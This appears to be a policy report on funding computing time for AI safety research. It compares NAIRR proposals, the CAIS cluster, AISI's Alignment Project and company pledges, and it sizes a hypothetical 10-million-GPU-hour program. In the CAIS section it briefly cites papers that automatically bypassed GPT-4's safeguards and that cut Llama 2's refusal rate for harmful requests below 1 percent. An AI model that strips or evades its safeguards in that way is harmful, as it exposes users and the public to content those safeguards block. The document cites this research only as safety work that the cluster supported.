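*Building a National AI Research Resource*, a 2021 Stanford University white paper by Ho, King and colleagues, considered three ways to share computing among university researchers. Having experts review every request would let the program choose carefully, but it would require a large staff and many volunteers. NSF's grants alone take nearly 240,000 reviews a year. Giving universities block grants to divide themselves would leave the program little control over who got the hours. Giving every eligible researcher a basic amount would be easy to run, but that amount would be too small for some projects.

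Ho and colleagues recommended a basic amount of computing, plus merit review for anyone who needed more. Canada's national service, Compute Canada, already worked this way. All eligible faculty received some, and about 15 percent won more in a competition. In 2021, 80 volunteers took about five months to review 650 requests.

A safety program could not easily copy the basic amount. Ho and colleagues wanted to offer it to anyone qualified to lead a university research project, partly because they found AI research too hard to define, and safety research is no easier to define. If a safety program gave hours to everyone, it would mostly support other subjects, but limiting them to safety researchers would require checking each applicant. Some safety researchers also work at nonprofit organizations, which Ho and colleagues left for a possible later expansion.

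The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended two tracks. In the first, federal agencies could award computing credits together with research grants, so teams would not have to compete twice. In the second, a central operator would run its own review. Its staff would answer small startup requests within two weeks, and panels would meet every quarter to judge larger ones.

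The Task Force suggested capping startup requests at about $1,000, enough for a class of students for a semester. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100, $1,000 buys 333 hours. The smallest of the four interpretability studies compared earlier used 480 hours, so even its team would have had to wait for a quarterly panel.

Other parts of the plan suit safety research better. The Task Force called AI workloads "extremely difficult to estimate in advance" and wanted teams to be able to get supplements or advances. Researchers need this flexibility when their next experiment depends on the last result. The operator would also publish a register of projects, with their research questions and methods, so outsiders could count the safety projects.

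In 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that academics would need access to trained models as well as computing. They expected companies to keep their best models on their own servers and let outsiders use them only by sending requests through an API. They proposed that NAIRR host some models, connect researchers to others, and let them spend their computing budgets on either.

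The platform proposed by Anderljung and colleagues would limit access to risky models and monitor for misuse. It could also let researchers fine-tune a model or analyze its inner workings remotely, without receiving its parameters. But companies would have to agree to it, which Anderljung and colleagues expected to be the hardest part.

A study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost less than $100 in computing, by one estimate. Giving each of the about 19,000 American doctoral students in AI five times that amount would have cost roughly as much as training one large model of the time. But the study probably used short prompts, and testing an AI agent on long tasks would cost far more.

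GovAI, the research organization which published the proposal, also advised the Task Force to require additional review for larger amounts of computing, because of the risks from models researchers might build. ACCESS also examines large requests more closely, but mainly to see whether a team needs the hours and can use them well. A safety program would need to review large requests for both reasons.

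### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The NAIRR pilot did offer some access to models. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) lists about $81 million in federal money and company contributions to the pilot, including up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The Center wanted Congress to make NAIRR permanent and the administration to prioritize explainability, meaning research on how AI systems reach their decisions. Reviewers could apply that priority more easily than the pilot's broad theme of trustworthy AI, but it would leave out much of the work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

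Companies have become another source of computing. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Imperial College and groups led by Oxford University and University College London will take part. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that Nvidia would provide capacity instead of cash and had yet to settle terms with the cloud companies that will supply the capacity.

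At $3 an hour, $50 million would rent almost 17 million GPU-hours, though Nvidia may value its computing differently. Nvidia named the participating groups in advance, so the pledge looks more like reserved capacity than an open competition. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) limits the term "public compute" to initiatives that use government funds, so the pledge does not qualify.

Other proposals would move computing to safety research inside AI companies. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks companies to commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time their models reach a set score on a capability index. The figure comes from a loose analogy to the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety.

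*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computers among customers, safety research and work on more capable models. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Also cutting work on more capable models lowers the probability by no more than one additional percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, so they are not forecasts.

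Companies could set aside much more computing time for safety research than a public program could. One percent of the 150,000 H100s that Meta or Microsoft was reportedly buying in 2024 would supply 13 million GPU-hours a year. But the company would choose the projects and assess its own products, so outsiders would still need computing time to check the results.

### How safety funders grant compute

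The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, offers free time on its cluster for research on machine learning safety. The cluster had 256 A100 chips in September 2025, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, but by November 2026 CAIS listed only 80. Running continuously, 256 chips would supply 2.2 million GPU-hours a year and 80 would supply 700,000.

CAIS told applicants that the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited, and its application form is now closed. In September 2025 CAIS accepted new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This let CAIS rely on another funder's review, much as XSEDE did, but new outside users without that grant could not get access.

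CAIS credits the cluster with supporting dozens of papers, most of them closely related to safety. One showed how to automatically bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another showed how to reduce Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful instructions to below 1 percent on a budget of a few hundred dollars. These papers match the cluster's purpose much more closely than the 2023 INCITE award did. CAIS's list doesn't give the GPU-hours behind each paper, so it doesn't show which kinds of project used them best.

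The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project more widely, to universities, nonprofits and companies around the world, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Applicants first sent a short outline, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned researcher. A panel that excluded those researchers assessed the final versions.

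AISI planned to choose the shortlist within a week of the September 10, 2025 deadline and make decisions by November 19. That would have taken ten weeks, less than half of INCITE's wait from deadline to first use. AISI announced the winners in February 2026, though it may have told them earlier.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft were also funders. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle mark down research that might embarrass it, though there is no public evidence that any did.

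The Alignment Project awards a mix of cash and computing, which suits teams with different needs. One winning team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control and may need very little computing. A Stanford team is testing a more predictable way to train models and will need much more. The Alignment Project normally pays the cash monthly in arrears, so teams have to cover their costs first.

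AISI promised another round for the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. This and the shrinking CAIS cluster suggest that safety researchers need a steadier supply of computing as well as a larger one.

Smaller funders offer other combinations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* let applicants choose any combination of cash, computing and office space, but gave priority to people who would work in person at the institute's hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

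Cash can also arrive quickly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how smaller powers can make AI safer, had an initial application meant to take under an hour. Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks on grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million.

### A program of 10 million GPU-hours a year

The program below is hypothetical. It has 10 million H100-hours a year, enough to keep about 1,140 GPUs running continuously, which is a fifth of the number in Isambard-AI. At $3 an hour, the time would cost $30 million to rent. The amounts given to each part are choices, and the rest of the calculation uses these assumptions:

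- **Quick grants** average 5,000 GPU-hours, with a limit of 20,000. Staff spend two hours on each application and approve 80 percent.
- **Large projects** average 200,000 GPU-hours, and a third of applications succeed. Three experts spend five hours each on an application, and computing staff spend another five.
- **The public evaluator** uses 50,000 GPU-hours per evaluation. That would keep a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro running on 64 H100s for a month, with a little to spare. Outside experts spend 100 hours a year reviewing the evaluator's work.
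- **Emergency projects** average 50,000 GPU-hours, and half of applications succeed. Two experts spend three hours each on an application.

| Part | GPU-hours | Projects | Applications | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick grants | 2 million | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Large projects | 5 million | 25 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Public evaluator | 2 million | 40 | None | 100 |
| Emergency pool | 1 million | 20 | 40 | 240 |
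| Total | 10 million | 485 | 615 | 2,840 |

Reviewing would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. The large projects are the most uncertain part of that total. If each large application took 100 hours, the highest reading of the British operators' estimate, reviewing them would take 7,500 hours instead of 1,500.

The largest quick grant allowed would cover one of O'Brien and colleagues' 15,632-hour training runs, which doesn't fit any of the current British routes for academics. An average quick grant would cover any one of the four interpretability studies.

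### If teams spend slowly

Suppose that large projects use only 60 percent of their hours in the first year and the rest in the second, because they have to hire people or adapt their code. They would leave 2 million GPU-hours unused in the first year. Quick grants would leave about 660,000 if they matched the 67 percent use of XSEDE's startup awards. The large projects therefore fail first, and the damage depends on how the program treats leftover hours:

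- If it cancels them at the end of each year, it wastes 2 million hours every year and leaves projects unfinished.
- If it lets teams keep them and continues to make 25 awards a year, the problem disappears in the second year. The old projects then use 2 million hours and the new ones use 3 million.
- If it tries to fill the machine at once by making 42 awards in the first year, their leftover hours leave room for only 14 new projects in the second.

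The best response is probably to keep making 25 awards and lend the first year's spare hours to short jobs. A strict rule for taking hours back, like Argonne's, would make more sense for teams that have stopped working than for teams that started late.

### If qualified reviewers are scarce

With two rounds a year, the program would receive about 38 large proposals per round and need about 113 expert reviews. If 37 reviewers were available, as estimated earlier, each would write about three. If only 12 could take part and each wrote at most four per round, they could finish 48 reviews, enough for 16 proposals.

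Over a year, the experts would review 32 of the 75 proposals. If a third of those succeeded, the program would support 11 large projects and leave 2.8 million GPU-hours unawarded. Quick grants would continue as before, because staff review them. The emergency pool could also run short of reviewers, since it needs 80 expert reviews a year and might need many of them in the same week.

The program could work around this shortage by asking for short outlines first, as the Alignment Project did. Staff could spend an hour on each of the 75 outlines and invite only 32 full proposals, which would let the program make all 25 large awards. But staff would then make most of the decisions, since they would reject 43 teams and the experts only seven. The Alignment Project similarly made about 700 rejections at the first stage and about 40 at the second. The program's staff would need to know the field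 well, and the program should let outside experts check a sample of the rejected outlines.

### Would cash or cloud credits do better?

At $3 an hour, the average quick grant is worth $15,000. A team with that much cash could rent cloud GPUs immediately and could also spend some of the money on access to a closed model or a research assistant. Giving the team hours on a government machine instead might only create work.

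Cloud credits solve part of this problem. Ho and colleagues describe CloudBank, an NSF-supported service that gives researchers access to several cloud companies through one website. It negotiates discounts and charges no overhead. Credits like these are probably the best way to make quick grants, especially if teams can also spend them on access to models, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Cash would still be better for projects that mainly need people.

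Renting is harder to justify for the large projects. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found that capacity equivalent to Purdue University's cluster would cost 2.7 times as much from Amazon and 5.5 times as much from Google over five years. In a study at Virginia Tech, Amazon's cloud cost almost nine times as much. If the lowest of these ratios still held, the large projects' 5 million GPU-hours would cost $15 million to rent but only about $5.5 million on a machine the program owned.

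That saving is uncertain, because the studies predate the H100 and owning a machine saves money only if it stays busy. Ho and colleagues also estimated that a new public cluster would take about two years to build. A safety program could start sooner by paying for a fixed share of an existing machine.

A more serious objection to the large projects than their cost is that they could produce better general-purpose models and little safety research, as the 2023 INCITE award did. To reduce that risk, the program could require applicants to name the safety experiments they would run, and release the second half of the hours only after seeing the first results. It could also adopt GovAI's extra review for the largest requests. These measures would make it harder for a team to win time with a broad promise, though they would not settle disagreements about which experiments matter most.

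### Are the two reserves worth keeping?

An evaluator with guaranteed hours doesn't have to compete for them, so it could waste them on weak tests. GPU-hours also don't give it access to a closed model. But an evaluator that had to wait for a competition would often miss the weeks after a model's release, when its results are most useful. The program could let an evaluator with guaranteed hours exchange some of them for model access, and it could publish how many hours the evaluator used. If the outside experts found poor work two years in a row, the program could move some of the hours to open competition.

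The emergency pool is the hardest part to defend. AI safety has no equivalent of a newly discovered virus, and a shortage of GPUs may not be the main obstacle for researchers in a crisis. The COVID-19 programs had mixed results even though the emergency was clear. Without defined rules for its use, the pool could sit idle or go to the director's favorite projects.

The program could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what counts as an emergency. One example would be a newly released open-weight model that can attack widely used software, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Until an emergency occurs, other teams could use the pool for jobs that save their progress and can stop at short notice, so few hours would go unused.

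The Task Force recommended reserving 5 to 10 percent of NAIRR's resources for discretionary use, including emergencies, so a 10 percent pool is at the top of that range. Starting with 5 percent would free 500,000 GPU-hours, enough for another 100 quick grants.
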